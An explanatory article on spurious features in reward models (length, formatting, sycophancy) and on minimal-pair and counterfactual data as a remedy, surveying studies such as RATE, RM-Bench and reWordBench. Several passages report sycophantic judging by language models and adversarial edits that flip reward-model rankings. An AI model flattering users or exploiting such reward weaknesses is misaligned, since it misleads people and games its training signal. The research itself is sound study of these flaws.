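# Minimal-pair preference data as a remedy for spurious reward features

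## What is a minimal pair, and what makes a reward feature spurious?

A reward model, usually built on a language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers use it in place of human judgement when they train a chatbot. The chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Faults in the scores lead to faults in the chatbot. For example, if the reward model gives extra points for length, the chatbot becomes long-winded.

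Such faults often start in the training data, which consists of comparisons between two responses. The better response tends to be better in several ways at once, and it may also be longer, tidier or more flattering. One proposed remedy is minimal-pair preference data, where people write or edit the two responses so that they differ only in the attribute that should determine which one is preferred.

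### How a reward model learns from pairs

The model is trained on preference pairs rather than correct scores. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains that this format is appealing because a rater may be sure which of two responses is better without knowing whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1. The labels are still opinions, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters work under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

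To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of contests between two items. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength *p*, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Now write each strength as e^r, where the score *r* can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

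P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of −2 gives 12%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which is the same as making this quantity small on average over the pairs:

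loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at 0, and 2.13 at −2, where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The slope of the loss curve has size 1 − σ(margin), so pairs that the model gets wrong change it much more than pairs it already gets right by a wide margin, which have little effect.

The loss depends only on the margin. Zhao points out that adding the same amount *c* to the score of every response to a prompt therefore does not change the loss, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). A score of 5 means nothing by itself. The same subtraction removes any attribute that the two responses share. This is easiest to see when the score is a weighted sum of features, which are attributes expressed as numbers. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind. It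 studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on the pairs without a separate reward model, but the loss has the same form. The margin is the sum of each weight times the difference in its feature, and one training step on a pair changes each weight in proportion to that difference.

Training on a pair changes the weight on length whenever one response is longer than the other, even if length had nothing to do with the rater's choice. If both responses are 200 words long, the weight stays the same. This rule holds only roughly in a neural network, because the same parameters are used for many features at once.

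Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question. The chosen one is cautious and admits uncertainty; the rejected one is shorter and leaves out a critical caveat. The label records only which answer the rater chose, not how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, so the model has to infer that from many other pairs. If caution and length rise together in nearly all of them, the model has little evidence for separating their effects.

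### Causal and spurious features

A causal feature is an attribute that should decide which response is better, such as correctness. A spurious feature is an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but should not decide the preference. Common examples are length, formatting and agreement with the user's opinions. Moya and colleagues represent this distinction mathematically by dividing a response's features into two blocks. One block captures how useful the response really is, and the other only correlates with the labels, through patterns that may not last once the model is in use. They also assume invariance, meaning that people's preferences stay the same if the spurious features change while the causal ones are held fixed.

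That assumption is an idealisation since, as the paper acknowledges, real raters sometimes prefer the longer of two answers with the same content. On this account, a feature is spurious if it should not govern what the model does, whether or not it sways raters.

Both definitions contain the word "should", so someone has to decide which features are causal and which are spurious. In one experiment, Moya and colleagues train a model to recommend hotels, and they count price, distance and rating as causal, and building age and lobby size as spurious. This is reasonable in a synthetic test, where the experimenters define what makes a hotel good, but a traveller who dislikes old buildings would count building age as causal.

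Statisticians use the word more strictly, calling a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other. That definition does not settle which features are spurious in a reward model. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight, which are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. The correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, yet moonlight would be a fair guide to the tide. In a first sample of 65 machine-learning papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not carry over to new data, was not one a human would use, or was socially harmful. A correlation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Raters use length themselves, so a reward model that uses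 it is quite human-like, but length is irrelevant to whether an answer is true.

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and say that each analyst must judge what matters for the use at hand.

A list helps in practice. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, train a reward model that writes out the differences between two responses before it picks a winner, and for that they need a rule about which differences count. Theirs is short:

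- differences in factual correctness, in the validity of the reasoning, or in meeting the prompt's explicit constraints are material;
- differences in length, decorative formatting or filler are immaterial, "unless specifically requested by the prompt".

If a user asks for a fifty-word summary, length becomes a causal feature for that prompt, and a reward model that ignored length would score responses incorrectly.

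Even a large dataset cannot show which reward features are spurious without someone's judgement. Suppose the longer response wins most of the pairs in a collection. The raters may like length, they may be rewarding knowledge because people who know a subject write more about it, or many of the prompts may have asked for detail. All of these would produce the same counts. Veitch and colleagues describe the difficulty formally for text classifiers. Whether a classifier ignores an irrelevant attribute depends on what it would do with altered versions of the text, which ordinary data do not contain. An analyst can check ordinary data for patterns that must appear if the classifier ignores the attribute, but those patterns can also appear when it does not. An experimenter can create the missing versions by rewriting a response so that only one attribute changes. This experiment shows only what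 raters respond to, so someone still has to decide what they should respond to.

### Four versions of one pair

The correct answer to the prompt "Why does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains?" is that water boils at a lower temperature there. The table gives four preference pairs for this prompt. Each response in a pair contains a right or wrong explanation of 12 words, with or without 20 words of padding.

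| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | There is a simple explanation for this. Air pressure is lower there, so water boils at a lower temperature. That is the reason why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. | Air pressure is lower there, so water boils at a higher temperature. | Correctness and length. The correct answer is also the longer one. |
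| Minimal pair | Air pressure is lower there, so water boils at a lower temperature. | Air pressure is lower there, so water boils at a higher temperature. | Correctness only. |
| Tie | Air pressure is lower there, so water boils at a lower temperature. | There is a simple explanation for this. Air pressure is lower there, so water boils at a lower temperature. That is the reason why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. | Length only. A coin toss decides which response counts as chosen. |
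| Aimed pair | Air pressure is lower there, so water boils at a lower temperature. | There is a simple explanation for this. Air pressure is lower there, so water boils at a higher temperature. That is the reason why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. | Correctness and length. The correct answer is the shorter one. |

Suppose a simple reward model gives *a* points for a correct answer and *b* points for every ten words. Its margin on the ordinary pair is a + 2b. Training can raise that margin by increasing *a*, *b*, or both, and nothing in the pair favours increasing *a* over increasing *b*. A model trained only on pairs like this one may well score a padded wrong answer above a short correct one.

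On the minimal pair the margin is just *a*. The two responses have the same number of words, so length drops out and the pair gives no evidence about *b*. Only a greater weight on correctness can reduce the loss. "Minimal" refers to the number of attributes that differ. The gap in quality can still be large, as in this example, where one answer is right and the other wrong. A minimal pair is therefore different from a pair of nearly equal responses, where a rater has to look hard to find the better one. Zhao warns that labels become noisy and expensive when the responses in a pair are too similar. This is less of a problem for whoever made the edit, because they already know which response they made worse.

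On the tie, correctness cancels out of the margin instead, leaving 2b or −2b depending on the coin. Some papers call this a neutral pair. A tie can also be used to measure reliance, which is how much the score changes when a spurious feature changes and the causal features stay fixed. Here only length differs, so the size of the margin is the reliance on length. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, measure reliance in language models in much the same way, using the margins on a set of ties held out from training.

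The aimed pair has a margin of a − 2b, so training on it favours a greater weight on correctness, a smaller weight on length, or both. The name comes from *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), which defines "aimed preferences" as those in which the truly better option scores lower on some spurious feature. The builder must know which feature to aim at and be able to measure it. The responses differ in correctness and length in both the aimed pair and the ordinary pair, and only the direction of the length difference changes.

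Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these constructions, partly because the same technique can produce any of them. That technique, counterfactual augmentation, adds edited copies of existing examples to the training data, each changed in one chosen attribute. For example, a good answer forms a minimal pair with a copy that has factual errors added, but a tie with a copy that has only been padded.

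### Where the idea comes from

The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics. In phonology, the study of speech sounds, it means two words that differ in a single sound and have different meanings, such as "pin" and "bin". Because the words are otherwise the same, the pair shows that English speakers treat /p/ and /b/ as separate sounds. Linguists later applied the method to whole sentences, which researchers now also use to test language models. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a benchmark for Romanian, has 508 pairs, most of which contrast a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. Its makers tried to keep the words and structure constant and vary only the property under test, but they had to drop 13 items with flaws, such as a second agreement error in one of the sentences.

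Researchers in language processing applied the same idea to test sets. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that dataset makers edit their own test examples in small ways that usually change the correct label. In one film review, a comedy that "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" becomes one that "creates a deep connection". Most of the original wording survives, so a model that relies on wording patterns rather than the reviewer's verdict will tend to miss the change. A contrast set therefore corresponds to the minimal pair. The tie corresponds to the stress tests that Veitch and colleagues study, which change something irrelevant ("tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food") and check that the prediction stays the same.

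Contrast sets and stress tests were first used to evaluate finished models. Training a reward model on minimal pairs raises the question of whether it then relies less on length, formatting and flattery. The method also has drawbacks. Someone has to make the pairs, and the edited responses may be unlike any the model will score in use, or may contain cues of their own.

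## How much do reward models rely on length, formatting and sycophancy?

A reward model that scores long responses higher on average may be rewarding length itself or something that tends to come with it, such as more facts or fewer spelling mistakes.

Suppose, as in an example from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), that the most negative texts in a test set also contain the most typos. A reward model that penalises typos but ignores sentiment would then score the positive texts higher on average, and so would seem to favour positive sentiment. Collecting more texts from the same source would not help, because the negative ones would still contain more typos.

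The quantity of interest is the average of

R(response with the attribute) − R(response without it),

where R is the score and the two versions of the response are otherwise identical. Statisticians call this an average treatment effect. For a spurious attribute, it is the model's reliance, measured on ties. Someone has to write the missing version of each response.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues give this job to the language model GPT-4o. For length, their instruction is to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. GPT-4o does not manage the second part. It corrects spelling and tidies formatting while it changes the length, so a comparison between the original and the rewrite measures length and tidying together. RATE deals with this by rewriting twice. For a short response, the steps are:

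1. Ask GPT-4o for a longer version.
2. Ask GPT-4o to shorten that longer version.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the short one from the score of the long one.

The comparison uses two rewrites and leaves out the original. GPT-4o wrote both, so both have clean spelling and tidy formatting, and the effects of these on the reward cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If the original is long, GPT-4o first shortens it and then lengthens the shortened version.

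One original in their data is a short, uncapitalised answer about the history of shooting games. The reward model ArmoRM scored it at 0.117, the longer rewrite at 0.155, and the re-shortened one at 0.147. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a length effect of 0.038 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives only 0.007, because most of the gain came from cleaning up the text. The paper prints eight randomly sampled examples from this dataset. The longer text scores higher in all eight under the first comparison, but in only five under the second. Eight examples are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how a single round of editing can create the appearance of a length bias.

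The cancellation depends on two assumptions. Write ξ for everything that the rewriter changes by accident. The first assumption is that these accidents follow the same distribution in both directions, so that GPT-4o is no more likely to fix a typo when lengthening than when shortening. The second is that the score is a sum, R = R₁(attribute and unchanged content) + R₂(ξ). The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

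R₁(long) + E[R₂(ξ)] − R₁(short) − E[R₂(ξ)] = R₁(long) − R₁(short),

which is the effect they want. Either assumption can fail. A rewriter might add headings only when it lengthens, or a typo might cost more in a formal answer than in a casual one. Reber and colleagues present the proof as showing that the method can work under some conditions.

They also tested RATE on a case where the true effect should be about zero. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much starting with a vowel affected the score. As they misspelt a larger share of the words, the estimates from comparing simple averages and from comparing originals with single rewrites both fell further below zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

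On several leading reward models of the time, the simple averages gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simple method. They also checked a reward model from NCSOFT, which had tried to correct several biases of an earlier model, including length. By RATE's measure, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the correction may have led the model to penalise complex answers.

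### Comparing reward models with people

A small effect is not always the right one. If an editor pads a good answer with repetition, readers will usually like it less, and a reward model that scores the two versions equally is out of line with them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore asked people to judge the same pairs as the models. They studied five features:

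- length, meaning extra words with little extra information;
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose;
- jargon;
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user;
- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones.

The researchers used 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated queries that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?". For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research. GPT-4o then used RATE's double rewrite to make a pair of responses to each query, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The judges were paid online workers, except for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the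 questions needed expertise.

The study tested four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, called Skywork. It reports two measures:

- **Skew** is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response with more of the feature. People have a skew too, which is the percentage of pairs in which the majority picks that response.
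- **Miscalibration** is the percentage of pairs in which the model and the human majority pick different responses.

Ideally, miscalibration is zero and skew matches the human skew, which may be far from 50%. Neither measure accounts for the size of the margin, so a pair that the model barely separates counts as much as one it separates widely.

The reward models scored the structured response higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, so the high rate alone doesn't show a severe bias. Miscalibration on structure was only 12.6%, by far the lowest of the five features.

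On length, the models' skew was 60.1% and people's was 33.7%. The models' skew is not far from indifference, which fits RATE's finding that length has a modest effect by itself. The gap arises mostly because people penalised the padding and the models did not. The models showed no general preference for jargon, but they also failed to penalise it, with a skew of 47.5% against 20.9% for people. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which models and people differed, was slightly over 50% for jargon, compared with about 49% if their choices had been unrelated. It was also over 50% for vagueness, where the models favoured the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs.

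Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Excluding structure, the average is about 46%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Some of that disagreement arises because the human judges often disagreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement among the three judges on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so the lowest possible value is 66.7%. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, which implies that the judges were unanimous on about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people choosing at random would be unanimous on 25%. For vagueness, the judges were unanimous on about 57% of pairs. The majority vote on a single length or sycophancy pair is therefore a poor guide to which response is better, so even a good model would often conflict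 with it. The skews are more reliable because they pool all the votes, although with 100 pairs each is uncertain by up to ten percentage points either way.

The length pairs also differed in more than length. In the paper's example, the short answer says that exercise improves the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds a mix of information and jargon by mentioning jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and cortisol levels.

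### Sycophancy in reward models and in judges

These data show no sign that the reward models favoured sycophancy more than people do. The models chose the flattering response slightly less often than people, who chose it about 50% of the time. The models still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, but this is hard to interpret because the human judges were so divided.

The study also tested language models as judges, which are general chatbots that developers use in place of human raters to pick the better of two responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A developer who labels preference data with such a judge could therefore introduce more sycophancy than human raters would.

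The result for reward models covers mild flattery in a single exchange. In the rewriting prompt, GPT-4o was told to validate the user's view without overdoing it. The pairs do not test whether a reward model favours responses that give in after the user pushes back several times in a long conversation.

### From the training data to the scores

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the skews in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Training on such pairs would tend to make a reward model favor both features.

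Bharadwaj and colleagues then measured how the difference in a feature within each edited pair correlated with the choice of response. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the model clearly favoured the features while people slightly disfavoured them. The researchers conclude that training can amplify small imbalances in the data.

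That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. All four models learned from the same collection, so there is no comparison with a model whose data lacked the imbalance. The size of the imbalance also does not predict the size of the problem. The models agreed with people about structure, which had the larger imbalance, but not about jargon, which was nearly balanced. Changing the data and retraining is a more direct test. When the researchers did this with edited pairs, average miscalibration fell to 32.5%.

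### Benchmarks built from small edits

Skew shows which way a model leans when only a surface feature changes, but not whether the lean is strong enough to make a wrong answer beat a right one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this. Its opening example pairs a correct response, which states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, with a wrong one that differs only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct response in this minimal pair 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong response raised its score to 4.66, above the correct one's.

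The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. For each prompt GPT-4o produced three versions of the chosen response and three of the rejected one: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each chosen version meets each rejected version, which gives nine comparisons and three kinds of accuracy:

| Accuracy | Which response has the more elaborate style | Score of a model that judged by style alone |
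|---|---|---|
| Easy | The chosen one | 100% |
| Normal | Neither | 50% |
| Hard | The rejected one | 0% |

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in October 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest, averaged 70.1% over all comparisons, and Nemotron-340B-Reward, which is more than forty times as large, averaged 69.5%. In the hard comparisons, as in aimed pairs, the better response is plainer than the worse one. State-of-the-art accuracy on these was 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. The models did respond to content, or they would have scored near zero, but a change of style was enough to reverse about half of the rankings.

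Only some of the pairs are true minimal pairs. For general knowledge, GPT-4o inserted errors into a correct response. For mathematics and code, it answered the same prompt several times, and the researchers kept one right and one wrong answer, which may differ in many ways. Responses matched for style also still differ somewhat in length. Among the long plain-text responses on general knowledge, the rejected ones average 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the chosen ones 351.

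*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench, an existing benchmark on which the best reward models of the time scored 95% or more. Some transformations add quotation marks or typos, some paraphrase the text or translate it into Spanish and back, and others rename the variables in code. Most change both responses in the same way, so the better response should remain better.

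Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on transformed versions of preference pairs. All ten lost accuracy, often falling below 50% on the harsher transformations. Among the seven conventional scoring models, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. The researchers also trained a standard reward model, whose accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning.

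The mathematics pairs in RewardBench show reliance on formatting most clearly. Every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong solution puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a model could score 100% just by preferring the boxed answer. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. That is still well above chance, so the reward models' scores depended partly on the mathematics, but part of the original accuracy came from the formatting.

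Some of the 28 changes are adversarial. One adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct code and "# good" after every line of the wrong code. The programs still run the same way, but few developers will meet such input by accident. The models also lost accuracy on typos and paraphrases, which are more realistic.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for changes that make a particular reward model reverse its ranking. One method finds the words to which the score is most sensitive, asks GPT-4o to replace them with synonyms, and repeats until the ranking flips. Another appends a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. In one example, the correct date for the signing of the US Declaration of Independence comes with a notice that the response may be harmful or misleading, and the reward model prefers the wrong date. Because the search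 stops when it succeeds, the flipped pairs show that such weaknesses exist, but not how often ordinary text would trigger them. The warning may also change the response's meaning, since a reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it says that it may be misleading.

The paper's main contribution is to examine the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates this activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, the paper measures how much the difference between the two responses shifts when the text changes, and it counts features with a large shift as unstable. A small classifier trained on the autoencoder's features detected flipped pairs much better than one trained on the raw activity, which suggests that a limited set of features accounts for many of the flips.

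### Cues in the benchmarks and in the datasets

RewardBench's boxed answers show that a test set can have shortcuts of its own. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched for more in RewardBench's successor, RewardBench 2. A language model proposed surface patterns and wrote each as a short piece of code, and the researchers kept those that predicted the label in two separate parts of the data. They measured each pattern's strength by its odds ratio, which is 1 when the pattern has no association with the label.

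In the Focus subset, responses with more than 300 words tended to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4), as did those with more than three bullet points (6.1). The phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with the chosen response in the mathematics subset (22.7), as were Markdown headings in the factuality subset (2.8). A reward model that gave higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers would therefore lose points in one part of the benchmark and gain them in another, and neither effect would be visible in the total score. The safety subset has the strongest patterns, such as apologetic language in the chosen response (25.5), but an apology there usually accompanies a refusal, which is often the correct behaviour.

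Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model on these patterns, so their results describe only the benchmark. A model may not rely on a pattern even if it is strong in the training data. In their experiments on text classifiers, one pattern had an odds ratio of 10 in the training data, yet removing it from the text had no reliable effect on either classifier's predictions.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, study which cues reward models pick up from their training data. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, separately on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair appearing in 20 of them. They measure memorisation of a pair as the average probability that models trained on it rank it correctly, minus the average for models not trained on it. Averages of 0.9 and 0.85 suggest that a general rule learned from other pairs already covers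 this one, while 0.9 and 0.3 suggest that models tend to get the pair wrong unless they have trained on it.

The models easily judged pairs in which the chosen response was longer or more complex, even unseen ones. They had to memorise pairs in which the shorter response won, including some where it was a single word. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models learn a rule in favour of length and memorise the exceptions. On new pairs, they can rely only on the rule. However, these are ordinary, unedited responses, so the preference for length may partly be a preference for the extra detail in longer responses. RATE's edited pairs are meant to separate the two. The measures of sycophancy had little influence overall. The models did worse on unseen pairs when only the chosen response adopted the user's framing, which again does not suggest a general preference for agreement.

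The strongest influences after the size of the raters' preference were incidental features of how the data were collected. In PRISM, a dataset of responses from 21 chatbots, the most important cue was which chatbot had written each response. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of the chatbots that people usually liked, and they did badly on unseen pairs where a less popular chatbot had given the better answer. The other dataset lacked this cue because one chatbot wrote all the responses to a given prompt. Models trained on it memorised pairs from a group of users who had almost all joined in a second wave of recruitment.

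These findings are associations, and the measured features explained only 39% and 33% of the variation in memorisation in the two datasets. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions. Few people would have listed the chatbot's identity as a spurious feature before looking at the data, and an engineer who edits pairs for length, lists and flattery leaves that cue in the rest of the data.

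## What did contrast sets and counterfactual data achieve in text classification?

Text classifiers, like reward models, can rely on spurious features. A classifier that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", for example, may base its decision on words that merely tend to accompany a label. Researchers have used small edits to texts both to test classifiers and to train them. The tests exposed weaknesses that ordinary test sets had missed, but training on the edited texts helped in some experiments and did harm in others.

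Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference. The model reads a premise, such as "Students are inside of a lecture hall", and a hypothesis, such as "Students are indoors". It decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, and some of their phrases predict the label. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in the training hypotheses, all of them in contradictions. A small model given only the hypotheses labelled 61.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

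### Contrast sets as a test

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. The edits were written by researchers who knew each dataset well, usually the people who had built it. They did not select edits for making a model fail, because the test would then have depended on that model's particular weaknesses. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes. The models they tested were at or near the state of the art in 2020 and had not been trained on contrast sets.

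| Task | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on the edits | Sets with every version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does a statement support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? (NLVR2) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

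To test whether the edits made examples harder to read, team members labelled original examples and ones their colleagues had edited, from four of the datasets. Their accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after, and the largest drop on any of the four datasets was 6.8 points. The models' lower accuracy on edited examples is therefore mostly due to weaknesses in the models, although the human readers were experts who knew the project.

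The last column of the table, which Gardner and colleagues call contrast consistency, looks more alarming than it should. If a model's errors on original and edited film reviews were unrelated, it would get both right about 79% of the time (0.938 × 0.842), close to the reported 77.8%. Sets with several edits are even harder to get entirely right. The measure is useful when individual answers change but average accuracy stays similar. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), for example, language models' accuracy on logic problems barely changed after successive edits, but many individual answers flipped.

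A contrast set can also reveal what a model is doing wrong. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase modifies "talks". If the phrase becomes "with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". A grammatical parser got both versions of such sentences right only 17.3% of the time, though the same type of parser scores above 95% on a standard benchmark. It seems to have learned which of the two words a "with" phrase usually modifies, and made little use of the rest of the phrase.

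Passing a contrast set is weaker evidence than failing one, because nobody can write every possible edit of a sentence and a model that handles the chosen edits may still fail on others. The method still exposes failures in more capable models. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) changed a single word or unit in programming tasks so that they required different code, and fewer than half of six leading models of the time adapted their code.

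### Training on edited reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used edited texts as training data. They asked crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite verdict applied, without making unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it.

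The table compares a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, with BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of other text.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edits | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both, about 3,400 in all | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
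| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear classifier's weights explain the first two rows. In the original reviews, "horror" goes with negative verdicts and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers left these words alone because they name a genre and express no opinion. In the edited reviews, "horror" therefore goes with positive verdicts, so the word misleads a classifier trained on one half and tested on the other. In the combined data, the word appears equally often with both labels, so it no longer helps to predict them.

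Replacing half of the original reviews with edited ones lowered BERT's score on the original test by 1.7 points and raised it on the edited test by 9. The gain could partly reflect the workers' editing habits, since the same pool of workers produced the training and test edits. Results on other kinds of text are better evidence. BERT trained on the mix of original and edited reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, against 80.0% when trained on the same number of original film reviews. On Yelp reviews it scored 89.4% against 85.3%, and on Twitter posts 82.9% against 79.3%.

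Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit SNLI pairs, changing either the premise or the hypothesis. BERT trained on 8,300 original and edited pairs scored 64.6% on pairs with edited premises, while BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 44.6%. On original pairs, the first model scored 73.5% and the second 77.8%. When only the premise is edited, the same hypothesis appears with a new label, so a model cannot succeed by reading the hypothesis alone.

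### An explanation from noise

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) use a small linear model to explain why a classifier would use "horror" when the text already contains the reviewer's opinion. In the model, a causal feature x₁ determines the label y. A spurious feature x₂ has no effect on y, but shares a hidden cause z with x₁. A regression gives x₂ no weight if x₁ is measured exactly, but if x₁ is measured with error, x₂ helps predict y because it carries some information about x₁ through z.

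A simple case shows the size of the effect. Let x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂ and y = x₁, where z, u₁ and u₂ are independent and have variance 1. If the error in observing x₁ has variance *s*, their formulas give

weight on x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s), weight on x₂ = s / (3 + 2s).

With no error, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. With *s* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as the error grows they approach 0 and 0.5. A network trained on limited data learns only imperfectly what the words of a review mean, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that this acts like observation error. An editor who changes x₁ without regard to z breaks the link between x₁ and x₂, so the weight on x₂ falls to zero even if the error remains.

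The model predicts that damaging the causal words in the training data should hurt performance on new kinds of text most. The researchers tested this by replacing words with random ones and retraining the classifiers. When they replaced all the words editors had changed, a linear classifier lost about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced all the words editors had left alone, it lost about 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp.

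BERT's results fit the prediction less well. It lost 31.4 points on Yelp when the edited words were replaced, but also 13.6 when the unedited ones were. So the words that editors leave alone are not all spurious, which turned out to matter for the method.

### Edits that cover too little

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested the edited inference pairs on unfamiliar text. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on three sets:

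- the 8,300 original and edited pairs;
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs;
- the 1,700 original pairs from which the workers had started.

Huang and colleagues tested the models on MNLI, which poses the same task with sentences from ten sources instead of photo captions. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals improved results, but the combined set did no better than an equally large set of ordinary pairs. One likely reason is that the combined set was less varied, because each edit repeats most of its original. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Since editing an example takes workers about as long as writing a new one, the researchers saw no obvious value in collecting edits this way for training.

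Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that whether counterfactual edits improve accuracy depends on the model and the amount of training data. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was about the same with the edits (60.2%) as without them (59.7%), while RoBERTa's was lower with them (70.0% versus 73.8%). The edits helped only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

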